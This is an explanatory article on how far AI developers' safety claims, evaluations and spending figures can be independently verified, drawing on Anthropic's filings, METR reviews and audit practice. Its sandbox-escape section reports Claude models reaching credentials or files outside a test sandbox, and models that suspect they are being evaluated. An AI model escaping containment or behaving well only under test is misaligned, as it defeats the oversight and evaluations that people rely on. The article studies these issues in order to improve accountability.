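# How far AI developers' self-reported safety spending and test results can be verified

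## What developers report about safety, and what it takes to check a report

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish what they spend on safety, how their models did in tests for dangerous behaviour, and whether a model has reached a level of ability at which the company promised extra precautions. Almost all of this is self-reported, meaning that it comes from records only the company holds. Verifying a self-report means establishing that it is accurate using evidence the company does not control. Some kinds of report can be verified much more fully than others.

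Two statements by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, illustrate the range of what developers report. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. The figure comes from the company's prospectus, which it had to publish before selling shares to the public and filed on 26 October as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A month earlier, in its *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged as low the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (roughly, a model acting on aims its makers did not intend).

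Suppose a stranger wants to check both. For the cost she needs invoices, contracts, a rule for what counts as computing and infrastructure, and permission to look. Some of the evidence even sits outside Anthropic, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell the company computing power and keep their own books. From her desk she can do a little arithmetic too. Anthropic reported $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025 and, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*, $7.33 billion for that whole year. That leaves $5 billion for the second half, so $8.95 billion continues a steep climb without an odd jump. (This only shows that the figures fit together, of course. They all come from Anthropic.)

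When a company reports that a risk is "low", an outsider could check the tests, the logs, the reasoning, and what the company means by "low". No supplier has a record to compare with the rating, as one would for a purchase. An uneventful year would not show that the rating was right either, because low and moderate risks both produce mostly uneventful years.

Safety spending is the money, staff time or computing power that a developer says it devotes to making its models safe. No accounting standard defines the term, so a computing bill, though easier to check, doesn't show how much of it went to safety.

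### What developers publish

A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model. It describes the model's safeguards and reports its evaluations, which test what the model can do or tends to do in order to judge how dangerous it is. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release and a risk report every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

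A risk report covers several models at once, some of them unreleased, and is more an argument than a measurement. The misalignment chapter in the August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* rests on eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. The chapter also lists limitations and includes Claude's own review of the assessment. Anthropic based the "low" in its September system card on this chapter, so checking it means checking all eight claims.

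Both documents are based on a safety framework, the policy in which a developer sets danger thresholds and commits to certain steps when a model crosses one. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company writes the policy, applies it and can revise it, and the August report lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anyone comparing two reports first has to check whether the thresholds changed between them.

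Developers also announce the resources they will commit. In its prospectus, Anthropic committed $200 million to work with governments on how AI changes economies and societies, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. After its listing, the company said it was moving dozens of employees from model development to cybersecurity, monitoring and safeguards, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Developers have also pledged shares of their computing power. They also answer questionnaires from outside groups, some of which turn the answers into a scorecard, a published grading of several companies against a fixed list of indicators.

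Money, staff and computing power are input measures. They show how much effort a company puts into safety, but a company could double its safety staff and learn nothing, or find a serious fault with a team of three. Test scores and threshold decisions are result measures, which come closer to what outsiders want to know, but developers choose which results to publish. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that almost all leading developers report scores on standard capability tests, while their reporting on tests of safety, fairness and similar concerns remains sparse.

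Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes a judgement beyond its test score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 defines the company's CB-2 threshold as the point at which a model can functionally replace the rare expert talent needed to develop novel weapons. Anthropic later had teams work through research scenarios with help from a newer model, Mythos 5.2, and graders have so far given no submission more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model fell short of CB-2 but complained that outsiders cannot tell what higher score would have crossed it. That seems right. Although a checker can confirm the top score of 3, whether it is low enough remains a judgement call until somebody writes down the pass mark in advance.

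### Five conditions for a checkable report

An everyday case helps here. A saleswoman asks her employer to pay for 212 miles of work driving. Five things make her claim checkable:

1. An agreed definition. The firm's rules count visits to customers and exclude the commute.
2. Records made at the time. She writes down the odometer reading at the start and end of each trip, and does not reconstruct the month from memory.
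3. Access for a checker. A clerk in the accounts office may see her notebook, the car and the customers' appointment lists.
4. A checker who does not depend on the answer. The clerk earns the same whether he accepts the claim or rejects it. Her own assistant would not do.
5. A penalty for a false report. If she invents a trip, she repays the money and may lose her job.

The conditions do not substitute for each other very well. Without the definition, she and the clerk can both be honest and still reach totals that differ by 60 miles. She can also pad the claim every month if there is no penalty, because she loses nothing when the clerk notices.

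Anthropic's computing bill does reasonably well on all five, though auditors usually review half-year figures less thoroughly than annual ones. Its safety statements do unevenly, and the first problem is their definitions. In the September system card, Anthropic wrote that it had measured no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the pace of its development work. METR, a non-profit that tests models and reviews developers' risk claims, worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

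Whether that contradicts the card depends on the meaning of "sustained" and "attributable". METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, with much uncertainty. The simplest arithmetic then gives an AI-attributable rate of about 1.7 times, which is below 2, but the interval extends well above 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

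METR published that verdict on July's models in November. An old judgement can be revisited like this only if the data from the time survive, and some of the evidence was poorly recorded from the start. In informal Slack polls, employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were working at around 12 times their unaided productivity on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into them. The estimates also can't be checked against a log, because nobody records how many hours a task would have taken without the model.

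Anthropic gave METR unusually good access. It showed METR data on training and computing power, gave it results for unreleased models and let it interview staff. The public saw less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, but the redactions mean that readers who used to take Anthropic's word now have to take METR's. That is an improvement, though they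 still can't check the conclusion themselves.

Independence is harder to judge from outside. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined for METR the very chapter that supports the word "low". They had only the company's internal risk report to work from, and Anthropic held the right to veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That speaks well of this review. But a veto does its damage through the reviews that never appear, and outsiders have no way to count those. (The reviewers themselves expected different terms in future engagements.)

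Penalties affect how a company describes risks. Anthropic filled 93 pages of its prospectus with risks, and acknowledged there that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. This is consistent with the system card, because a prospectus lists what could happen and the card gives a view of how likely it is. But investors can sue over a risk that a prospectus leaves out, so companies try not to omit any. A developer that too readily rates a risk "low" in a system card has so far risked mainly its reputation, though legislators have begun to attach fines to false safety reports.

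### Accurate, repeatable and still misleading

Even a report that meets all five conditions can mislead, because asking whether it is true combines several questions. Verification means checking whether the report matches what happened. Replication means running the same test again to see whether the result is the same. Validity is whether a test measures what people claim its result shows. The clerk verifies the 212 miles by comparing the notebook with the odometer, and he could replicate them by driving the route. If the firm then uses mileage to measure how good she is at selling, neither check shows whether that measure is valid.

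Anthropic's test for sandbox escapes raises the same difficulty. A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment meant to contain a model. Anthropic deliberately weakened one and ran more than 1,800 scenarios in it, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

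An auditor could count the logs and find the same 56 or so escapes, and another laboratory could rerun the scenarios and also get about 3%, although differences in test set-ups complicate the comparison. But Mythos 5.2 produced remarks suspecting an evaluation more often than any earlier recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes behaviour in real use harder to predict. If the model keeps to the rules mainly when a task looks like a test, the 3.1% rate is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere, even though it is exact and repeatable.

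It is unclear how much to discount the figure. Opus 5.5 escaped in 3.3% of scenarios although it voiced such suspicion less often, which suggests that suspicion does not explain the whole drop from 39%. But a count of remarks misses any suspicion that a model does not put into words, so recounting the logs cannot settle the question. That requires a different kind of evidence, and Anthropic says it also draws on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and research into the model's inner workings.

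### Error, selection and falsehood

Reports can mislead because of honest error, selective reporting or deliberate falsehood, and a check that catches one of these may miss the others.

An error is an honest mistake, such as the saleswoman writing 221 for 212. In a safety test, it might be a faulty scoring script or a mislabelled model version. The twelvefold productivity estimate could well be an unintended exaggeration. Checkers can find many such mistakes by rerunning the test or recounting the data. Errors can make results look better or worse, but people look harder for mistakes in results they dislike, so the errors that remain probably make the company look better.

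Selective reporting misleads by omission, even though every stated figure is true. The saleswoman reports each mile correctly but leaves out that a customer paid for her petrol. The estimates of Anthropic's speed-up show how much the choice of scope can matter. In the system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, Anthropic reported an acceleration of 1.7 times; METR arrived at 1.9 because it included newer models that the company had not released. The gap is small, well inside METR's margin of error, and gives no reason to suspect a motive. But thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and the pace was otherwise unchanged, and that the unreleased models rule this out.

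*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders can seldom tell from public information whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. To check, they would need a list of every test the company ran, including those it never wrote up. A marked redaction is better in this respect than an unmarked omission, because readers at least know where the gap is.

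METR has not accused Anthropic, in its published conclusions, of reporting anything it knew to be untrue. The harshest charge comes from thezvi, who wrote of being "gaslit" when Anthropic decided, days after METR's report, that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research. However, METR's estimate was for a newer internal model, and the early version of Mythos 5.2's underlying model that METR tested was stronger at AI research than the released version. thezvi considers the models close enough for his objection to stand. Even if he is right, Anthropic may have sincerely believed its conclusion. Proving that a company lied requires evidence of what people inside it knew at the time, and a checker who sees only the files the company hands over will not get that evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits, of which only the highest would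 let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

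## How audits make company accounts checkable

Auditors of company accounts also work mostly from files that the company provides. Their advantage is that payments leave records with suppliers and banks, and auditors have a routine for checking the accounts against those records. Checking a single computing bill involves most of the steps in that routine.

### From invoice to signed opinion

Suppose a cloud company rents chips to Anthropic at $2 per chip-hour, and Anthropic uses 20 million chip-hours in December 2025. (The price and quantity are invented.) On 9 January the cloud company reads its meters and sends an invoice for $40 million.

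Anthropic's bookkeepers enter the bill in the ledger, its running record of transactions. Under accounting rules, a company records a cost in the period when it used the service, so the $40 million belongs to 2025, although the invoice arrived in 2026. A bookkeeper who enters it under January 2026 understates 2025 costs by $40 million.

Internal controls are a company's own routines for catching such mistakes. An employee compares the invoice with the contract price and Anthropic's usage logs, and the engineer who ordered the chips can't approve the payment. Auditors test whether staff follow these routines, because good controls let them examine fewer bills.

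Next the auditor draws a sample, usually all of the largest bills and a selection of the rest. The auditor traces each sampled ledger entry to its invoice to find invented or inflated costs, and traces invoices and bank payments from early 2026 back to the ledger to find omitted ones. A company that wants to look profitable has more reason to omit costs than to invent them, and only the second check would find a missing December bill.

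The auditor can also write to the cloud company and ask what Anthropic owed it on 31 December. Auditors call this a confirmation. The reply has to go straight to the auditor so that no one at Anthropic can change it.

Auditors always find some errors. Say the auditor samples $500 million out of $3 billion of smaller bills and finds that the ledger understates them by $2 million. If the other bills resemble the sample, the total understatement is about $12 million (2 ÷ 500 × 3,000). The auditor asks the company to correct the errors it can, then judges whether the error that may remain is big enough to matter. If it isn't, the audit firm signs an opinion that the accounts present the company's finances fairly "in all material respects".

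### How much error the opinion allows

Under US case law, an error is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Auditors set a numerical threshold for this before they start. Common rules of thumb are 5% of profit before tax or, for a loss-making company, 0.5% to 1% of revenue. Anthropic had revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), so a 1% threshold would be about $46 million. The missing December bill would be just below that.

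Anthropic's auditor may have chosen another base for its materiality threshold. Operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), and 1% of that would be about $127 million. US auditors don't have to publish the threshold they used, although British auditors of listed companies do. An error below the threshold still matters if it turns a loss into a profit or hides a fraud.

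Assurance is the level of confidence that an independent professional states in a report. An audit gives reasonable assurance, which is high but not a guarantee. A review gives limited assurance. The reviewer questions managers and looks for unusual changes in the figures, but does not test invoices or write to suppliers. She concludes only that she is not aware of any material change the accounts need. She might still catch the missing bill if December's computing cost looked unusually low compared with November's.

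US rules require a company of Anthropic's size to include three years of audited income statements in its prospectus, in this case for 2023, 2024 and 2025. Figures for later months can be unaudited, though auditors commonly review them. The audit requirement therefore covers the $7.33 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in 2025, but not the $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026 or any other half-year figure.

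Investors also don't yet have an auditor's opinion on Anthropic's internal controls. Large listed companies must obtain one every year, but a newly listed company may leave it out of its first annual report. Anthropic's first opinion is therefore due with its 2027 accounts.

### Two losses in one set of accounts

Anthropic reported an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. The table also shows the 2025 figures. The 2025 net loss comes from the draft prospectus, as reported in The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

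| | 2025 (audit required) | First half of 2026 (no audit required) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $4.59 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $7.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.06 billion | $693 million |
| Net loss | about $42 billion | $80.7 billion |
| Part of the net loss due to revaluation | $34.3 billion | $72.4 billion |

The operating loss is the amount by which the cost of running the business exceeds revenue. The net loss also includes everything else, most of which was a revaluation of convertible notes (loans that the lender can swap for shares) and similar instruments. For example, an investor might lend a company $100 with the right to swap the loan for shares currently worth $100. If the share price doubles, those shares are worth $200, so the company raises its recorded debt to $200 and records a $100 loss, though it has paid out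 no cash.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts quotation marks around the word "loss" and calls the company profitable. He is right that the company did not spend the money, but the charge records a real cost to the other owners, because the lenders can now claim shares worth far more than they lent.

Readers can check the sum even if they disagree with the definition. Hindustan Times lists yearly revaluations since 2023 of $1 billion, $5.4 billion, $34.3 billion and $72.4 billion, which add up to $113.1 billion. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed $113.2 billion of its accumulated deficit to such changes, a difference due to rounding. Subtracting the revaluation and the operating loss from the half-year's net loss leaves about $7.7 billion unaccounted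 for, which readers can look for in other items of the income statement.

Reported revenue also depends on how a company defines it. Customers who buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft pay the cloud company, which keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Anthropic appears to count the full price as revenue and the fee as a cost, since its sales and partnership expenses include the fees. A company that counted only what it received would report lower revenue but the same operating loss on identical sales.

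Companies also invent their own measures. Anthropic defines "Run-Rate Revenue" as usage fees from the last 28 days multiplied by 13, plus monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). Accounting standards don't cover this figure, and a good month inflates it because any extra usage fees are multiplied by 13. But anyone who has the two fee totals can recompute it.

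Mowshowitz, citing Bloomberg, gives Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter of 2026 as 11%, which on revenue of nearly $17 billion would be a profit of almost $2 billion. But Anthropic's amended filing reported an operating loss of $567 million for the same quarter, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Adjusted margins commonly leave out the cost of paying staff in shares, which could plausibly explain such a gap. An investor who saw only the adjusted figure would think the company was making money that quarter.

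### What changed before the listing

The preliminary prospectus published in October left third-quarter revenue blank. Some commentators accused Anthropic of hiding a bad quarter. Mowshowitz thought this unrealistic, because the company had had only 26 days since the quarter ended to prepare accounts to prospectus standard. The National Law Review pointed out that a company that wanted to hide its results could have ended its figures at June instead of printing blanks for September.

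The accusation soon lost most of its importance, because accounts in a US prospectus must be recent. Anthropic's June figures would generally have been too old from 13 November, so it needed newer ones to list after that date, and it supplied them in an amendment on 2 November. The newer figures mattered to investors because the June accounts ended with a quarterly operating profit of $974 million, the company's first in the period shown, and the company made a loss again in the next quarter.

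In the same amendment, Anthropic filled in its table of contractual obligations, which had been blank in the first confidential draft, five confidential amendments and the October filing. The total was $895.4 billion. Others had calculated lower totals from the contracts described in the October filing. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reached roughly $637 billion from the named computing contracts, and The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the New York Times counted up to $807 billion. These totals can differ without anyone having added wrongly, because some agreements depend on how much capacity a supplier delivers and each total includes a different set of commitments.

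The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, reads draft prospectuses and can ask a company to clarify or substantiate its claims, but this review is not an audit. Anthropic had to state on the cover of its prospectus that no regulator had "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The company could not sell shares until its registration took effect, as The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO* explains. It then priced its shares at $83, raised a record $81.3 billion and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

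### Safety spending in the prospectus

Anthropic's draft prospectus, which Reuters reviewed in September, contained no figure for safety spending. In it, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and wrote that the returns on it were unclear, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The Indian Express also reported that the company had not disclosed its spending on safety research.

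Coverage of the October version mentions related items, including the $200 million for work with governments and a plan to put 5% of Anthropic's shares into a public benefit fund, but neither of these is a safety budget. Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, which is not a spending figure either. The National Law Review's account of the November amendment describes new figures for revenue and contracts but none for safety. Reporters can overlook a number in a filing of several hundred pages, so the absence of a safety spending figure is well supported for the September draft but only probable for the later versions.

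Anthropic's cost categories would obscure safety spending anyway. Revenue plus the operating loss gives total operating costs of about $17 billion for the half-year. Computing and infrastructure accounted for $8.95 billion, and sales, marketing and partnerships for $3.2 billion, which leaves about $4.8 billion for everything else. According to Daily Sabah, the computing line covers cloud fees, data-centre rental, equipment leases and energy. That line groups costs by what the company bought, and a safety researcher's experiment may run on the same rented chips as a customer's query and be billed on the same invoice.

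The auditor's opinion covers only the financial statements and their notes, so it wouldn't cover the risk factors, the account of the business or Anthropic's description of its safety work. It also wouldn't cover Anthropic's statement in a September blog post that about 6% of the computing power used for its AI research went to safety in a sample week in July.

The banks that sell a company's shares usually ask its auditor for a "comfort letter", a private report on numbers in the prospectus that are outside the financial statements. US standards restrict these letters mainly to figures that come from accounting records under the company's financial controls. An invoice total would qualify, but a share of computing power measured over one week probably would not, unless Anthropic tracked it as carefully as it tracks its money.

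### Liability for a false prospectus

Investors can also sue over the unaudited parts of a prospectus. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can claim damages if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a fact needed to keep it from misleading. They don't have to show that anybody lied, and the company has almost no defence except that the buyer knew the truth or that something else caused the loss. Its directors and the underwriting banks can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably, which gives them a strong motive to check the prospectus before putting their names on it.

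Auditors are liable under Section 11 for the accounts they audited, but SEC rules exempt their reviews of interim figures. If the $8.95 billion figure turned out to be false and an auditor had only reviewed it, buyers could sue Anthropic, its directors and its banks under Section 11, but not the auditor.

Damages cannot exceed the price at which the company offered the shares, so the theoretical maximum here is about $81.3 billion. But the Supreme Court held in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023) that buyers must trace their shares to the registration statement they are challenging. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, according to The Tech Portal. If some of those shares were unregistered, someone who bought on the exchange that day may struggle to prove that hers were registered.

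Opinions are also harder to challenge than facts. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion does not become an untrue statement merely because it proves wrong. It can still mislead if the company omits facts about how it formed the opinion, such as that it never made the inquiry a reader would expect. Much of what Anthropic tells investors about safety is opinion or a warning that things may go wrong. For example, the company wrote, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose," which is almost impossible to falsify. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes this line with some scepticism.

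Deliberately lying in a registration statement is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Section 11 of the Securities Act does not cover a system card published outside the offering documents, though newer safety laws carry their own penalties.

### The seller's record

Sometimes outsiders can see both the buyer's and the seller's record of a contract. In June 2026, Anthropic's largest known computing contract was public only because the seller, SpaceX, had described it in the filing for its own share listing. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* used that disclosure, company announcements and leaked investor materials to reconstruct Anthropic's finances, and warned that none of the material was audited.

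SpaceX recorded an agreement with Anthropic worth $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* in the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors. Four months later, Anthropic told investors it had agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity was available, Hindustan Times reported.

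The two records don't contradict each other, because Anthropic signed or amended several agreements with SpaceX between May and October. Three years at $1.25 billion a month comes to $45 billion, so the contract in SpaceX's June filing accounts for well under half of Anthropic's total. Even $3.1 billion every month from May 2026 to May 2029 would come to only about $115 billion, so some of the later agreements probably run beyond May 2029. SpaceX now has to publish regular accounts, so an outsider can compare its later filings with Anthropic's.

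Checking a company's spending against its suppliers' filings works less well for the biggest suppliers. Anthropic has committed at least $114.5 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, but Cape Fear Advisors notes that these deals appear in the sellers' filings only as part of larger totals. Outside readers can't separate them out, but an auditor can by asking each supplier to confirm its balance with Anthropic.

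Some suppliers have an interest in how their customer's accounts look. Amazon and Google each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and both resell Claude, so neither would gain from bad news in Anthropic's accounts. But a supplier that confirmed a false balance would also need to make its own audited books agree with it. That would be riskier than a false entry made by one company alone, because it would involve more people and leave more evidence.

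### Developers without a prospectus

OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027. It filed confidentially in June, so the SEC may have seen its accounts, but the public has not. A private US company generally has no duty to publish accounts. OpenAI's investors and lenders may well receive audited ones, but everyone else depends on leaks and on what its suppliers and partners disclose. Outsiders trying to check OpenAI's costs today are in roughly the same position as Augment was with Anthropic in June.

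Other developers are part of listed groups. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which publishes audited accounts every year. Alphabet reports the cost of developing its general AI models together with other shared corporate costs, so readers can't see what DeepMind alone spends. DeepMind's British company files its own accounts in the UK, but a subsidiary's accounts leave out work that the group does elsewhere. Meta's AI work and xAI, which SpaceX owns, are also parts of larger groups.

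Materiality makes this worse at a large company. Alphabet earned about $120 billion before tax in 2024, and 5% of that is $6 billion. An auditor who used this 5% rule of thumb for the whole group could sign its accounts even if the ledger misstated a laboratory's costs by $1 billion, unless something else made the error material. For a smaller company like Anthropic, the same error would be far above the threshold.

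### When the auditor accepts the wrong evidence

Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to hold €1.9 billion in bank accounts in the Philippines. In June 2020 it admitted that the money probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency within days. The audit firm EY had approved its financial statements for about a decade.

To check a company's cash, an auditor writes to the bank, and the bank replies directly to the auditor. The Financial Times reported that for several years EY, Wirecard's auditor, did not get this direct confirmation from a Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to keep up to €1 billion. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from a trustee who supposedly looked after the money. Some of this evidence appeared to come from outside the company, but it had all passed through people who could forge it.

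Journalists had questioned Wirecard's business for years, as had investors who bet against its shares. The German financial regulator responded in 2019 by temporarily banning such bets and filing a criminal complaint against reporters. Wirecard then hired another audit firm, KPMG, to clear its name, but KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not verify much of the disputed business. When EY pressed for proof of the €1.9 billion that June, the two Philippine banks replied that Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents were false.

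## Defining and estimating what a developer spends on safety

There is no agreed definition of safety spending. An auditor with every invoice, payslip and computer log from a frontier developer still could not calculate a total until somebody told her which costs to count. By contrast, the Philippine banks could settle whether Wirecard's €1.9 billion existed because everybody agreed on what a bank balance is.

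### Five items, three totals

Take an invented developer that spends $10 billion a year on research. Five items in its budget have something to do with safety.

| Item | Cost | Share of research spending, counting down to this line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment research | $200 million | 2% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | $100 million | 3% |
| Misuse filters | $400 million | 7% |
| Security of model weights | $300 million | 10% |
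| Training that makes a model both safer and more saleable | $1 billion | 20% |

Counting only alignment research and tests for dangers might put safety at 3% of a developer's spending. Adding filters and security might raise the figure to 10%, and including everything that could be called safety might raise it to 20%. These differences come from the definition of safety spending, not from arithmetic errors or hidden expenses.

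Alignment research is meant to make models pursue the aims their developers intend. Almost everyone would count it as safety spending, but it overlaps with product work. OpenAI's 2023 announcement *Introducing Superalignment* gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of the company's alignment techniques at the time. In this technique, people rate a model's answers, and training then pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. It also helped make ChatGPT pleasant enough to use that OpenAI could sell it.

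There is good reason to count danger tests as safety spending, because a developer runs them in case its model might help someone build a weapon or break into computers. But a test of hacking skill also tests programming skill, and the developer may advertise a high score.

Misuse filters scan customers' requests and the model's replies and block harmful ones. Their cost rises with traffic. If the invented developer doubled its customers, its filter bill might go from $400 million to $800 million, and its safety share would rise from 10% to about 13% even though no request was checked more carefully. Many accountants would treat the filters as a cost of serving customers, in which case they don't belong in research spending.

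A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without any filters, so securing them protects the public. It also protects the company's most valuable property, so a developer would pay for this security even if it cared nothing for the public.

The billion dollars of dual-purpose training matters most, because it is as large as the other four items together. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled why a company would pay for such training out of self-interest. One supplier sells access to a model, and several competing firms use it in their business. A travel agency's chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency's reputation would suffer. Tsoy writes a firm's cost per unit of output as

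c = a + b/n^β

where n is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, and b and β set how expensive accidents are and how fast more data reduces them. If β were one half, four times as much data would halve the accident part of the cost. Firms will pay more for a model that costs them less to use, so the supplier earns back some of its safety training through its fees, even if it is not liable for accidents.

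By that argument, counting the whole billion as safety spending would credit the developer with work it would have done for profit. Leaving it all out would also be wrong. Tsoy found that the supplier may invest less than would be best for the industry, because its customers keep part of the gain, so the profit motive alone may not produce enough of this spending. (The model covers everyday failures such as toxic replies, but not catastrophes.) A fair count would include only what the developer spent beyond the most profitable amount, but there is no record of what a purely profit-seeking version of the company would have spent on the training run.

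### Dividing shared staff and computers

Even with an agreed list of what counts as safety work, a developer must still split the costs that several kinds of work share. Suppose a software team costs $600 million a year and maintains the systems that all research runs on. Alignment researchers are 8% of those systems' users but use 2% of the computing power. The developer could reasonably divide the team's cost by users, which adds $48 million to alignment research, or by computing power, which adds $12 million.

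Computing time is also hard to price. If the danger tests use 50 million chip-hours at $2 each, they cost $100 million. But if the developer runs them overnight on its own chips, which would otherwise be idle, the extra cost is mostly electricity, perhaps $5 million at 10 cents per chip-hour. The lower figure is closer to what people mean when they ask how much a company sacrifices for safety, because it counts only what the developer gave up to run the tests, whereas the higher one also reflects the cost of buying the chips.

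To estimate its spending on safety staff, a developer needs to know how employees spent their time. A researcher who studies why a model gives false answers may use the same experiment for alignment research one day and to improve a product the next. If she keeps no timesheet, her manager will estimate the split from memory at the end of the year.

A developer can report a higher share of spending on safety by relabelling its budget, without doing any more safety work. Suppose it spends $1 billion of a $10 billion research budget on safety, or 10%. It spends another $500 million of that budget on cleaning its training data, which mostly means removing duplicates and junk but also removes some dangerous chemistry. If it renames the whole cleaning programme "data safety", the share rises to 15%. If it instead moves $2 billion of product engineering out of the research budget, the same $1 billion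 of safety work becomes 12.5% of an $8 billion budget.

Company accounts have a partial remedy for this. A company that changes how it classifies a cost generally has to restate the previous year's figure on the new basis. If a developer did the same, readers would see 15% for both years instead of an increase. A developer could go further and publish the items separately, so that readers who don't count dual-purpose training as safety spending could subtract it. People could then check the figures without first agreeing on a definition.

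### OpenAI's pledge of a fifth

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The summary at the top of OpenAI's announcement included a number: the company was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". ("Compute" is the industry's word for computing power.)

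OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", which fixed the amount in July 2023, and spread the commitment "over the next four years" without a schedule. Many people took this to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power, but the company went on buying chips that the commitment didn't cover. The South China Morning Post reported it as 20% of the power the company "has secured over the next four years", a small change in word order that makes the base sound as if it would grow.

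The size of OpenAI's pledge depends heavily on how it is read. In an invented example, OpenAI has 100 units of computing capacity in the first year and doubles it every year, to 200, 400 and 800, for a total of 1,500 units over four years. If the pledge means 20 units in each year, it comes to 80 units, or about 5% of the total. If it means 20 units spread over the four years, the share is 1.3%. A reader who assumed it meant a fifth of the company's capacity throughout would expect 300 units.

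The team didn't know which reading applied. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, interviewed about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work for Fortune. One said the company never set a clear way to calculate the 20%, and that the commitment could have meant 1% or 2% for three years, with most of the computing power coming in the fourth. All of them said the team never got close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

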